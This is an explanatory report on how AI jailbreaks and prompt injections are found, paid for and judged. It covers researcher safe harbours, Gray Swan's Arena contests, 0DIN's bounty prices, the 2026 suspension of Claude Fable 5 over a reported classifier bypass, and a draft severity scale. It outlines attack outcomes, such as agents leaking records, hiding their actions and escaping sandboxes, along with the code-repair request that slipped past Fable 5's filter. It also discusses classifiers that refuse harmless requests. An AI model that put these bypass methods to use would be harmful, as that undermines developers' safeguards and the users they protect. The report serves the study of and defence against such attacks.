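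A suspension can end more than one project, since a researcher may need the same account for other work. Longpre and colleagues report that some people responded by choosing less sensitive subjects or sharing their findings only with close contacts. If so, the companies' rules may have discouraged work on the most serious dangers.

Researchers also risked being sued. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims over unauthorised access to a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers attempts to get around technical protections on copyrighted works. How these laws apply to jailbreaks is uncertain, but the cost of a lawsuit could deter even a researcher who would eventually win.

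Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. The company would treat their access as authorised and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make clear that the researcher had followed its rules.

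The second commitment is a technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account, since a promise not to sue is of limited use to someone who can no longer access the model. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise honest research, offer an appeal after a suspension and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also promise not to block research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

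In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publication would break the law. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. It gives the company time to prepare a fix and the finder a date after which they can normally publish. If a flaw affects several companies, each needs a warning before that date. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement, as publicly described, sets no date after which testers can publish.

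Longpre and colleagues argue that malicious users who broke the rules would gain nothing by claiming to be researchers, because protection would depend on what they did. They also insist that a company shouldn't have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed.

This answer works better for lawsuits than for dangerous biology, because a court can decide afterwards that someone acted maliciously but can't take back the information they obtained. The proposal includes an alternative that suits biology better, in which universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would use its own access keys and take responsibility for misuse. This would keep the vetting but reduce the company's control over who tests its product, unless the company accepted only a few friendly partners.

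Neither commitment would protect researchers from criminal prosecution, since a company can't make promises for the government. In 2022, the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues recommend clearer government guidance for AI, especially where generating certain content is a crime.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after receiving an early draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues thought the limits were still unclear. Most of the other safe harbours they examined covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts.

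In its public announcements of the biology bounty, OpenAI doesn't promise testers legal protection or exemption from account bans. Accepted testers work through a dedicated platform and may receive such promises in the agreements they sign. The announcement of the Safety Bug Bounty doesn't mention legal protection either.

People who look for biology jailbreaks without an invitation can't be paid through OpenAI's public bounty, and OpenAI can suspend their accounts if they repeatedly seek practical help with dangerous biology. It acknowledges that account enforcement is a "coarse tool" and offers vetted organisations a separate route to more sensitive biological information. But that route is for scientific work such as developing medicines, and OpenAI still monitors the people who use it.

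## Open competitions and standing markets for jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI run bounties on their own products and choose who takes part. Other organisations let outsiders attack many developers' models at once. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, holds prize contests on its online platform, the Arena. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, buys jailbreak reports year-round through its 0DIN programme.

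### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan opened the Arena in September 2024. Adults can register from anywhere except Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. Gray Swan bans automated tools in its general rules, so entrants have to write their attacks by hand.

Entrants don't need a background in AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in about a year, or less than $10 a challenge. Kahn puts Gray Swan's community at about 15,000 people, based on participation in its chat channel. Six weeks later, Gray Swan (2026) claimed more than 23,000 red-teamers, though the two figures may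 count different things.

AI companies sponsor many of the contests in which entrants attack their models, and some are also Gray Swan's customers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan told entrants in 2025 that it did not train its defences on their attacks, but Forbes reported in May 2026 that the company used Arena data to train both its automated attacker, Shade, and its filtering software, Cygnal. Either the policy changed or one of the accounts is wrong. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

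### The 2025 agent competition

The Arena's largest published contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with UK AISI as a sponsor and judge. The targets were AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as a calendar or a database. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and entrants got every model to produce every target behaviour.

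Each scenario gave the agent a job, simulated tools and a set of rules, and gave entrants a forbidden outcome to bring about. In one, the agent was a medical clerk and the entrant had to obtain another patient's records. Gray Swan hid the models' names and released new scenarios every week.

A computer program judged some results, for example by checking whether the agent had used a forbidden tool. Three language models voted on results that depended on what the agent wrote. Entrants could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at UK AISI. The US AI Safety Institute also joined as a judge, which Gray Swan (2025) announced four days before the competition ended.

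Instant verdicts helped entrants improve their attacks, but also helped them exploit the judges. In one scenario, entrants had to make the agent write in French, which its instructions forbade. One entrant asked it to repeat "week-end" 100 times, and the judges accepted the result. Zou and colleagues found such cases by reading a subset of the submissions. They do not estimate how many of the 62,000 successes were like this, but they applied a stricter judge when selecting attacks for later experiments.

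Zou and colleagues call all of these attacks prompt injections. However, the direct attacks come from the user, much as in a jailbreak, and only the indirect ones come from a third party. Their results differ greatly:

| Forbidden outcome | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a forbidden goal | 7.0% | – |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
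| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The 4.8% figure for prohibited content is the most relevant to jailbreaks, though that category includes song lyrics as well as malicious code and scams. The overall 12.7% rate combines direct and indirect attacks, so it would overstate how often users got these agents to give forbidden help. Direct and indirect attacks used different scenarios, which may partly explain the gap between the columns.

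### Attempts as a denominator

The 12.7% rate is successes divided by user sessions, and a session can contain several attempts. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%.

A later Arena contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar spread. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Every attack was an indirect prompt injection, and in nearly all scenarios the agent also had to hide what it had done from the user. Entrants could try an attack privately before submitting it to the judges.

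| Measure | 2025 agent competition | Later prompt injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Successes ÷ all attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Successes ÷ user sessions | 12.7% | – |
| Successes ÷ attacks submitted for judging | – | 12.8% |
| Scenarios broken at least once, by model | 100% for every model | 35% to 100% |

A low rate per attempt is compatible with a break in every scenario because entrants made so many attempts. If they had spread the 1.8 million attempts of 2025 evenly, each combination of model and scenario would have received:

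1,800,000 ÷ (22 × 44) ≈ 1,860 attempts

An agent has an even chance of surviving 1,860 independent attempts only if it fails on no more than about one in 2,700. An agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts is fairly robust against someone who tries ten times, but would probably still count as broken in this contest.

The rate per attempt leaves out how the successes are distributed. In the later contest, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. An even spread over 37 scenarios would give about 324 attempts for each. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, the chance of breaking a given scenario would be:

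1 − 0.995^324 ≈ 80%

Entrants would then have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke only 13. Either the model was much weaker in some scenarios than in others, or entrants concentrated on a few of them. A company deploying the model would learn more from the list of 13 broken scenarios than from the 0.5% figure.

The contest judged each submission only once, so neither figure measures how reliably each attack worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

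### Transfer between models and the effect of size

In 2025, attacks that broke one model often worked on others, especially if the first model was robust. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which nobody had attacked during the contest. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten per scenario broke nearly all of them on most models.

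Results from the later contest suggest that attacks transfer better from robust models to weaker ones than the other way round. Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, where success rates ranged from 44% to 81%. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open-weight model, worked on Opus. Entrants could adapt an attack from one model to another during the contest, so some of this transfer may reflect deliberate reuse.

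This asymmetry affects what organisers can safely publish. Gray Swan released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model. It gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's own models and on open-weight ones. Only the UK and US government institutes received the full data.

Zou and colleagues found little sign that larger models were more robust. They describe GPT-4.5 as about ten times the size of GPT-4o, but its robustness did not improve in proportion. Attack success rates were very different for o3-mini and o4-mini, although the two models had similar abilities. Newer models were generally no more robust, and more computing time for reasoning made little consistent difference.

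Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with models' scores on difficult science questions, which measure capability rather than size. The correlation was −0.31, so capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in success rates, and with only 13 models even this could be chance. Within the Claude family, more capable models resisted better, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. Differences between developers were larger, which suggests that training matters more than capability.

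### The 2026 relaunch for agents

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Its prizes total $300,000, more than seven times the pool for the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the new contest, and Gray Swan planned to add scenarios every week until 2 November.

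Entrants attack "production agent harnesses", according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, so attacking one is closer to testing a finished product. For the earlier prompt injection contest, Gray Swan asked companies to switch off any filters around their models. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the public Arena now has guardrails. He did not say whether these include all the classifiers and account monitoring that ordinary customers face.

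Gray Swan also runs private arenas, where vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails. On the public platform, a person must supervise each agent under test, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent loses the right to compete. Gray Swan checks beforehand whether agents can escape its simulated environments.

The new contest should give a more realistic picture of prompt injection, but it will reveal little about jailbreaks because the user is the victim in every attack. Fredrikson says that jailbreaking the best-defended chatbots took many hours in 2024, though skilled entrants could usually do it within about a day. The contest can't show whether jailbreaking still takes that long.

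### How 0DIN buys jailbreaks

0DIN accepts reports on commonly used models from many developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In its terms, 0DIN (2026) offers $500 to $15,000 depending on severity, the quality of the report and when it arrives. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists more specific prices:

| Type of flaw | Listed price |
|---|---|
| Extracting a model's internal parameters | $15,000 |
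| Planting harmful or misleading material in a model's data | $5,000 |
| Escaping the restricted environment where a model runs code | $2,500 |
| Getting past a model's guardrails | $500–$1,000 |
| Revealing a model's hidden instructions | $100 |

Jailbreaks are near the bottom of 0DIN's price list. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak and OpenAI up to $50,000, so anyone with access to those programmes has a strong reason to submit a serious biology jailbreak to them. 0DIN probably receives more of the easier, narrower jailbreaks. It also doesn't accept jailbreaks on some subjects, such as illegal drugs on Claude models.

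Selling a jailbreak is awkward because a buyer who has read it no longer needs to pay for it. 0DIN therefore recommends that a finder start with a summary. It replies within three working days with a likely price range, and the finder can then decide whether to send the details. 0DIN tries to verify the report within two weeks and pays within 30 days of agreeing a contract.

Finders who wait to report a flaw risk losing money to someone else who reports it. For a low-severity flaw, the first report earns the full price, the second earns half, and the third earns a fifth. For more serious flaws, people who report the same one within seven days share the payment.

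After agreeing a contract, 0DIN tries to send the affected company an overview, and the company can ask for the full report. For flaws in applications, 0DIN normally gives a company it has reached up to 120 days before publishing. For flaws in models, it publishes only once it judges that the flaw no longer matters much on mainstream models. An unfixed jailbreak could therefore stay private indefinitely, as it could under OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement, but 0DIN can warn several developers about the same attack.

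Someone who submits a jailbreak to Mozilla may still be breaking the model developer's terms of service by testing the model, because Mozilla's permission does not bind other companies. Longpre and colleagues proposed safe harbours to address this problem.

### Retesting old jailbreaks

0DIN keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and runs them all on each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on its successor, Opus 4.8, a fall of 30%. Eleven worked on Claude Fable 5, but that test ended early when Anthropic suspended access.

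Retesting shows whether a developer's fixes last from one model to the next, which a single bounty can't, and it costs little once the catalogue exists. But Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so the counts can't be converted into success rates. A count of 91 would be a 91% success rate if the catalogue held 100 jailbreaks, but less than 1% if it held 10,000. He also doesn't say how many times 0DIN tried each jailbreak.

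The fall between models is evidence that Anthropic got better at stopping known attacks. It is weaker evidence of progress against new ones, because the catalogue is a fixed test and Anthropic may have trained against some of the same techniques.

0DIN has a commercial interest in these results. Hall's post promotes the 0DIN Scanner, a product for testing models against known attacks, and calls such testing essential. A count of surviving jailbreaks helps to sell the product. The figures may still be correct, and Hall credits Anthropic with the improvement, but nobody outside 0DIN can check the figures without access to the catalogue.

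### What different prizes encourage

The 2025 competition offered several kinds of prize, as set out in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*:

| Prize | Total | How entrants earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | By breaking the most combinations of model and scenario |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | By taking an equal share for each break |
| First breaks | $25,800 | By being first to break one model in every scenario of a wave, for $300 |
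| False refusals | $10,000 | By finding the most distinct harmless requests that agents refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | By being among the first 50 new users to score a break, for $100 |

Paying for every break draws people towards easy targets. If each break earned $5, the figure Gray Swan used as an example, then at the success rates from the later contest, 200 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro would produce about 17 breaks and earn $85, while 200 on Claude Opus 4.5 would produce one and earn $5. Hiding the models' names makes it harder to choose the weakest at the start, but entrants can find out which it is by trying them. The sponsor gets many examples for training, mostly from models already known to be weak.

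Gray Swan limited this on the leaderboards by counting only one break per person for each combination of model and scenario. After a success, an entrant gained more by moving on to another combination, which favours breadth and attacks that need little adjustment. In the later contest, the largest family of near-identical attacks, all from one entrant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

A prize for the first break favours people who work quickly and those who already have a collection of techniques. Once someone has won it, others have less reason to keep working on that model, so the organisers may never learn how many other weaknesses it has. The date a model joins the contest also matters. Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 late in the 2025 competition, after entrants had practised for weeks, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against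 it.

Novelty is harder to reward because someone has to decide what is new. 0DIN pays only for original reports of attacks that affect the latest generation of a model. This discourages people from resubmitting old attacks with small changes, but it also gives them no reason to report that an old attack still works, so 0DIN has to test for that itself. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33 Prizes* describes a small contest with four $250 awards for qualities such as elegance and skilled persuasion. The organisers avoided speed prizes because entrants didn't all get access at the same time. Awards like these may bring in unusual ideas, but elegant attacks aren't necessarily dangerous.

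Anthropic reserved the top prize in its February 2025 challenge for a universal jailbreak. Such a rule directs effort towards the most dangerous attacks, but few people win, and someone with a narrow jailbreak may not bother to report it.

The prize for false refusals is unusual and useful. In most bounties, a company could reduce the number of breaks by making its model refuse more, and nobody would earn anything for reporting the false refusals.

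### How selection affects the results

Contest totals can overstate how broad the testing was. In the prompt injection contest, the top 50 of the 464 entrants accounted for about 88% of activity, averaging roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 each for the rest. The published success rates therefore mostly reflect the attempts of those 50 entrants.

This also makes the rates less certain than they appear. Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82% for agents with ordinary tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The narrow interval depends on treating the attempts as independent. They are not independent if one person sends hundreds of versions of the same idea, and a contest with a different top 50 might produce a rate well outside the interval.

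The rewards affect who stays. The 2025 prizes averaged about $86 per entrant and under $3 per successful attack. Gray Swan also offered the ten best entrants fast-tracked job interviews, which probably mattered more to some people than the money. Professional testers can earn more elsewhere, and people with rare scientific expertise have little reason to enter.

Contests that target AI agents may narrow the group of skilled entrants further. Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Fredrikson believes a student without a technical background could become competent fairly quickly. Until more newcomers become skilled, a fall in success rates from one contest to the next could be due to better models, harder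 scenarios or fewer skilled entrants.

The ban on automated tools excludes a kind of attacker that companies have to expect. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections by practising against other models. In a replica of the Arena contest, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). Human red teamers succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

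The comparison comes from OpenAI, and neither article gives the number of attempts on each side. Training GPT-Red also took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest projects of that kind, which few attackers could afford. Still, Dziemian and colleagues described their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single injection, because entrants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. GPT-Red's result suggests that a stronger attacker can do much better under similar conditions.

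## How Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn over a reported jailbreak

Bounties and contests count jailbreaks, but a count doesn't show how serious each one is. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak three days after the model's release, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone for more than two weeks. The government and Anthropic gave incompatible accounts of what the jailbreak could do, and most of the evidence that could settle the matter is private.

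### From release to suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that detect dangerous requests, including those about cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. These guardrails were meant to keep ordinary customers from using abilities that Anthropic said could cause serious damage.

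Anthropic had tested the guardrails with its own red team and an external bounty. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. The formula used earlier for Anthropic's first bounty gives an upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours of testing, which is roughly one working day for 40 people. The result therefore did not rule out a jailbreak being found soon after the public had access.

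A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator made the first prominent jailbreak claim within days. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes an allegation that Fable 5 gave guidance on exploiting low-level software flaws. Anthropic replied that the posted material gave no meaningful help with a sophisticated attack. Nobody has publicly confirmed that Pliny had a universal jailbreak.

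A separate report from Amazon led to the government's order. The times below are US Eastern and come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's statements.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June, night | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
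| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The order barred foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. In *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

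The order came less than a day after Amazon's call. In between, officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the report. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026).

### What the Amazon report tested

Amazon's report is not public. The most detailed outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards on disclosing software flaws. She read the report at Anthropic's request and told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

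In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source software with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

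Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that such scripts could become working demonstrations of an attack, but the paper discussed no new flaws in real software. She thinks the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders is to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix.

Anthropic first described the findings as a few minor flaws that were already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

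The government's account is much more serious. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company was given no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic declined to withdraw the model while it still didn't know what was wrong.

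Fox Business also reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. This is hard to reconcile with the paper Moussouris describes. The other companies may have had different evidence, but Anthropic believed on 12 June that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

| Claim | Source | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
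| The technique exposed only flaws that weaker models can find | Anthropic | Moussouris's description of the report, but no test data |
| The workaround opened Mythos's full cyber abilities | Fox Business | None |
| Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away | The NSA, according to press reports | None; the review is private |
| A China-linked group had gained access to Mythos | An unnamed source quoted by Semafor | None |
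| Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak | Sacks | Conflicting accounts of private calls |

Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that it was unclear which organisation was behind the suspected Chinese access or how the White House had found out about it. Anthropic said officials had not raised the matter when they discussed the jailbreak.

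The order, like the report, is hard to examine. The government published no rule or order describing it and disclosed no standard of evidence or appeal process, according to Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*. eWeek reports that some export-control experts argued the government had no legal authority to impose it.

Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read the paper, so the letter is weak evidence about what the technique could do, though it is good evidence of how much defenders value these models.

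Amazon has not publicly defended the report. Its spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Press accounts disagree on whether the White House requested the test. When access returned, *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by the security chief of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, praised the new guardrails without mentioning the June findings. The post says the guardrails' most important aim is to keep deep vulnerability research out of adversaries' hands.

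The newsletter Resilient Cyber points out that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main infrastructure provider, and also offers competing models. Amazon could therefore gain from Anthropic's difficulties as a competitor or lose from them as an investor, so its interests don't help to establish who was right.

### A narrow break with a powerful model behind it

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests that the classifiers block out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous behaviour, is more serious than a minor one but less serious than a universal one. On 30 June, Anthropic said that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious.

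The Amazon report, as Moussouris describes it, cannot settle this disagreement because the researchers chose code with flaws that weaker models could also find. The examples therefore give no sign that Fable 5 provided anything special, but they also don't show where the technique would have stopped working. If the classifiers allowed a repair request because it looked like routine maintenance, they might also have allowed one for code with flaws that only Mythos could find.

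The comparison Anthropic describes covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A better experiment would use code with flaws that weaker models reliably miss. Testers would run the technique on Fable 5 many times and compare how many flaws the model found with how many Mythos 5 and the weaker models found. The result would support Anthropic if Fable 5 did no better than the weaker models, but if it came close to Mythos 5, the government would have had good reason to worry, however trivial the original examples were.

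Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. This is a strong objection to a rule based on jailbreaks alone, because Davies and his colleagues at UK AISI had reliably found even universal jailbreaks.

The government seems to have had a different rule in mind. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos, and that future models at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. TechSpot, citing The Economist, relayed Senate testimony that may explain the concern; its headline said Mythos had reportedly cracked the NSA's classified systems. A stricter standard for a more dangerous model is reasonable, but a rule based on Mythos's abilities needs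 evidence that the jailbreak gives access to those abilities, and the government has published none.

The episode may also make companies less willing to let outsiders test their models. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Nolan that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A company that could lose its main product within a day of a jailbreak report has a reason to hold testers to strict confidentiality agreements or invite fewer of them.

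### The safety margin and the new classifier

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. Suppose the owner of the bookshop tells its assistant not to discuss the last five chapters of any novel, to reduce the chance of accidentally revealing an ending. A customer who tricks the assistant into describing a picnic in one of those chapters has got past the rule without learning the ending. Anthropic says the Amazon technique did something similar.

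Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging or fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

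Finding software flaws appears in both the high-risk and low-risk categories, depending on what other models can do. The distinction is difficult to apply because people may not know how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, so a classifier that checks the request has to estimate the difficulty. As other models improve, requests should move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one, so Anthropic would have to keep updating the boundary.

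Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any earlier release. At launch, its classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* described the classifiers as almost certainly stricter than those on any other frontier model. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post, copied on gwern.net, that they were stricter than ideal.

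After the order, Anthropic trained another classifier to detect the technique in Amazon's report. The company says this classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the output may be too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% figure covers only a technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to stop, so it doesn't measure how long an attacker would take to find another. To measure that, Anthropic would need skilled testers to attack the updated system and record their hours. The figure is hard to interpret even for the known technique, because Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how much they differed from the originals.

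Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic, the only public source for their assessment, says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, experts in the department that issued the order thought highly of the guardrails that prompted it, although strong guardrails can still have a serious gap.

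The new classifier may also make little difference to someone who uses Amazon's technique on easy flaws, because it sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. The block would matter only if the technique also worked on harder code that Opus 4.8 couldn't handle.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no rate. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would hurt defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that attackers can turn to foreign or open-weight models, while the organisations most in need of help will never qualify for Mythos. Opus 4.8 still answers flagged requests, so users usually get a weaker answer rather than none. But users doing difficult security work may have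 chosen Fable for its stronger answers.

Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. It first narrowed the safety margin for biology, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes. In November, early testing of Fable 5.2 showed about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Blocks can fall because the safeguards refuse fewer harmless requests or because they miss more attacks, so outsiders would need separate block rates for harmful and harmless requests to check this claim.

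The November release also gave Claude Enterprise customers access to the stronger model, Mythos 5.2, through a code-scanning product, even if Anthropic hadn't accepted them into its verification programme for cybersecurity work. This partly answers Moussouris's complaint, but it doesn't help defenders without an enterprise contract.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the dispute was harder to resolve because companies and governments had no common way to grade jailbreaks. It began drafting a shared grading system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version soon after Fable 5 returned. Tom's Hardware reported on a later draft in November, so some details may have changed.

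The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond other available tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets or tasks on which the technique works.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill at prompting someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

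The sum determines a provisional level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to stop the technique. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

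The table gives illustrative scores for an invented jailbreak that gets a model to find flaws other tools seldom find in one family of software. The jailbreak takes an expert many tries, and only a trusted researcher knows about it. The capability axis runs from 0 to 4, and the other axes are assumed to do the same.

| Axis | Reported privately | Posted online | Free tools find the same flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
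| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 1 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | Not scored |
| Total | 6 | 10 | CJS-0 |

The model's answer is the same in all three columns. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw discovered in widely used software in 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it that December, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same answer today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

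### Objections to the draft

The scale would probably not have resolved the Fable 5 dispute, because both sides could accept it and still rate the jailbreak at opposite ends. If the technique gave users nothing beyond what weaker models offer, as Anthropic maintains, its capability gain was zero and its rating would be CJS-0. If it gave users Mythos's full abilities, as Fox Business reports, it would score near the top for capability gain and breadth.

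The developer also has an interest in the baseline, because showing that other models produce the same answer can help it keep its product on sale. Anthropic ran the Fable 5 comparison itself, and could have influenced the result through its choice of models, the number of tries it gave each one, and how much help it included in the prompt. If a weaker model finds a flaw after a tester points it to the right file, it may not be able to find the flaw unaided. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic biased its comparison, but outsiders can't rule it out without the prompts and results.

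An independent body could reduce this problem by running the same test on a fixed list of models. Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing, which could be a start. The government would need to publish at least a summary of the results, or it would only replace the company's private judgement with its own.

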